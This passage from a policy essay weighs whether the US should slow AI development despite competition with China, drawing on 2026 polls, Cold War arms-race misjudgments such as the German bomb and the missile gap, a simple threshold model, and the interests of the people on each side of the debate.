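| Politico (Goddard), September 2026 | Is it acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Split |

Support for caution falls as the stated downsides grow. Gallup's question mentions neither China nor losing, and people favor rules by about nine to one. When the stated consequence is falling behind, the public is divided, and Trump's voters in particular want to keep the lead. An older survey by America's New Majority Project also found that the prospect of Chinese leadership can weaken support for limits on AI, although only a minority preferred rapid development even then.

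People also distinguish between regulating AI and halting it. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. Voters preferred required safety standards to an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

These results count against Karnofsky's expectation, at least for the American public in 2026. But polls measure which answer people choose, not how much they care, and his point was about what moves them to act. The China argument does seem to move people in Washington. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

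Many Americans are also wrong about who is ahead. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was. Another 18% considered them equal, and a third weren't sure. The more careful tests of that period put American models ahead by four to eight months.

### Szilard and the German bomb

Americans have misjudged a rival's weapons before. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two groups of brilliant, well-meaning people who joined an arms race against a dictatorship that was not racing them.

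The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he feared what it could lead to. Then German scientists split the uranium atom, and he came to believe that Hitler might get a bomb first. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped to write, warning President Franklin Roosevelt of the danger and asking him to support American research. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP.

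In June 1942, Germany decided against a similar effort. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, also could not guarantee that an explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The Allies did not learn of Germany's decision until late 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, then resigned because the reason for his work had disappeared. No other scientist on the project did so. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

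Belfield thinks the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, since a peacetime government would have struggled to justify the spending. Nobody can check that figure, but the project did help a real rival, because Soviet spies stole enough of its secrets for the Soviet Union to test its own bomb in 1949.

The scientists' decision in 1939 still looks reasonable, and Belfield calls it arguably right given what they knew. Their later conduct is harder to defend. For more than two years, they raced against a programme that Germany had already declined to build, and nearly all of them kept working after they learned this.

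### Ellsberg and the missile gap

In the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force. The Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite in October. In November, the Gaither Report, a secret study for the White House, warned of a "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. With that many, it could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate.

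In 1961, intelligence agencies lowered the estimate. Ellsberg remembered the new figure as four missiles, against about 40 American ones. A declassified estimate from that September gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, still far below several hundred. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had helped create the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

The correction also changed Ellsberg's view of what the Soviet leaders wanted. They could have built many more missiles in the three years after their first test, when the missiles would have given them the greatest advantage, but chose not to. He concluded that they probably weren't pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. Yet the American build-up continued, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles.

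Secrecy made both mistakes last longer. According to Ellsberg, the threat of deportation kept Rotblat from explaining why he had left. The Army and Navy had doubted the missile gap, but officials sidelined their objections and then classified the new estimate above Top Secret.

### When the rival's programme was real

Belfield chose these cases as warnings and told a critic that they don't show whether people imagine races more often than they miss real ones. A longer list of cases includes both kinds of error.

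| Threat | What the other side believed | What was true | When the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Germany might be ahead | No large programme after June 1942 | Late 1944 |
| Soviet bombers | Hundreds in the mid-1950s | About 30 of the main jet bomber in 1956 | After spy flights began in 1956 |
| Soviet missiles | Several hundred by 1961 | A handful | 1961 |
| American biological weapons | The United States would cheat on the 1972 ban | It had ended its programme | Announced in 1969, but Soviet officials didn't believe it |
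| Soviet atomic bomb | About a decade away | First test in August 1949 | September 1949 |
| Soviet biological weapons | No large programme, though suspicion grew after 1979 | The largest programme in history | After a scientist defected in 1989 |

The United States also had a real rival in developing the hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists opposed a crash programme in 1949, but Soviet physicists were already working on the weapon. The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union followed in 1955. Historians still disagree about whether American restraint would have slowed the Soviet work or given the Soviet Union the lead.

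These cases support checking whether rivals are racing before starting to race, and deciding in advance what evidence would be a reason to stop. They don't justify a general assumption that rivals aren't racing. For AI, Belfield suggests watching for signs such as leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and unusual movements of computing power or government money.

The simple model shows how sure an actor needs to be that the race is real. Suppose that if the race is imaginary, the actor has a 0.9 chance of leading at either speed. Slowing is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.8475, which is 0.09 more than racing. If the race is real, slowing is worth 0.0675 less than racing, as in the base case. Racing is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the race is real is above

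0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0675) = 57%.

If the rival's aligned future is valued at −0.5, much worse than extinction, the threshold falls to 24%. This is a fair defence of Szilard, whose rival was Hitler. But the threshold applies again whenever new evidence arrives, and by late 1944 the chance that Germany was racing was close to zero.

### Can talk of a race create one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in a chapter that Rendall and colleagues cite. He thinks the story that China is racing to reach superintelligence and dominate the world comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he writes that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. He fears that the story about China could come true if enough people act on it.

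American officials describe the stakes in winner-takes-all terms. Trump has repeated that "whoever wins AI wins", and in September 2026 he said that winning would itself help to deal with AI's risks. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the same week that the country must not lose, according to IANS's *US cannot lose AI race to China* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June that America could lose its lead of six to nine months through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Democrats have used similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Joe Biden as saying in his farewell address that "America — not China — must lead the world" in AI.

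Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, explains how such statements could backfire. Chinese leaders hear them too, and if those leaders came to believe that the loser would be permanently at the winner's mercy, they would have good reason to catch up whatever the consequences, or to stop the country in the lead by disrupting the supply of advanced chips, much of which comes from Taiwan. Americans would then see the Chinese effort as proof that they had been right.

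The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, and the best example is an anecdote. In the first line of an AI plan published in July 2025, the White House said that the United States was in a race "to achieve global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai told the Americans that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. If many Chinese advocates had the same experience, race talk has already weakened the people who would support a joint slowdown.

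Werner also points to China's limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and to a $47.5 billion chip fund announced in May 2024. Both measures are large, but China imposed the limits in response to American export controls, not speeches. The fund was China's third in a decade, so the policy predates the controls. The American fear of losing the race dates from 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, though Americans may have exaggerated that plan.

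If race talk strongly influenced Chinese policy, years of it should have produced a national project to build AGI. So far there isn't one, and Transformer notes that the government has not pooled the country's computing power for one. Race talk has probably added to distrust but not yet changed the main direction of policy, though it could become easier to believe as AI grows more powerful.

### Is caution the overrated frame?

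People in the competition frame make a similar accusation against cautious people, and some of the evidence supports them. One complaint is that cautious people ignore the harm done by delay. According to *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026), the investor Marc Andreessen has written that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called such preventable deaths a form of murder. That charge assumes that the AI would have worked as intended, but delay could indeed lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would lead to treatments that prevented 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would result in about 600,000 more deaths. Nobody could name the victims, so a delay attracts less blame than an accident that kills the same number of people.

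Cautious people have also raised false alarms. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse in the meantime. That delay did little harm, but a habit of treating each new model as dangerous would do more, and it would make people less likely to listen when the danger was real.

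Belfield's account of RAND is another warning for people in the caution frame, though he meant it mainly for those tempted to race. Ellsberg and his colleagues worked 70-hour weeks and believed they were saving the world. Ellsberg and another young analyst didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. Belfield has heard people who work on AI risk say the same about their own pensions. Members of a small group that shares a frightening idea can reinforce one another's fears, whether of Soviet missiles or misaligned AI. They may also discount threats outside their field, as the West did with Soviet biological weapons.

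Trump and his allies dismiss calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). A general slowdown could protect companies that are already ahead, which is one reason people dispute who should set the pace. But talk of a race also serves these companies. In 2017, OpenAI invoked China when it wanted government money. In 2026, when it was one of the leading companies, it called for limits on AI.

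The critics have interests too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky co-led Open Philanthropy when he wrote his essay, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. Open Philanthropy also funded research groups that shaped Biden's restrictions on chip exports to China, so money from people worried about AI risk has also helped the competition frame. Hyams, who calls the China argument "a self-serving con", sits on the board of a political fund that supports AI guardrails.

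Almost everyone in this debate gains from their own position, so warnings deserve more weight when the speaker loses something by giving them. Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An American politician who supports chip controls that cost American companies sales is more believable about China than one who only wants fewer rules for those companies. By this standard, the Trump administration's warnings about losing to China deserve less weight, because it also allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips there.
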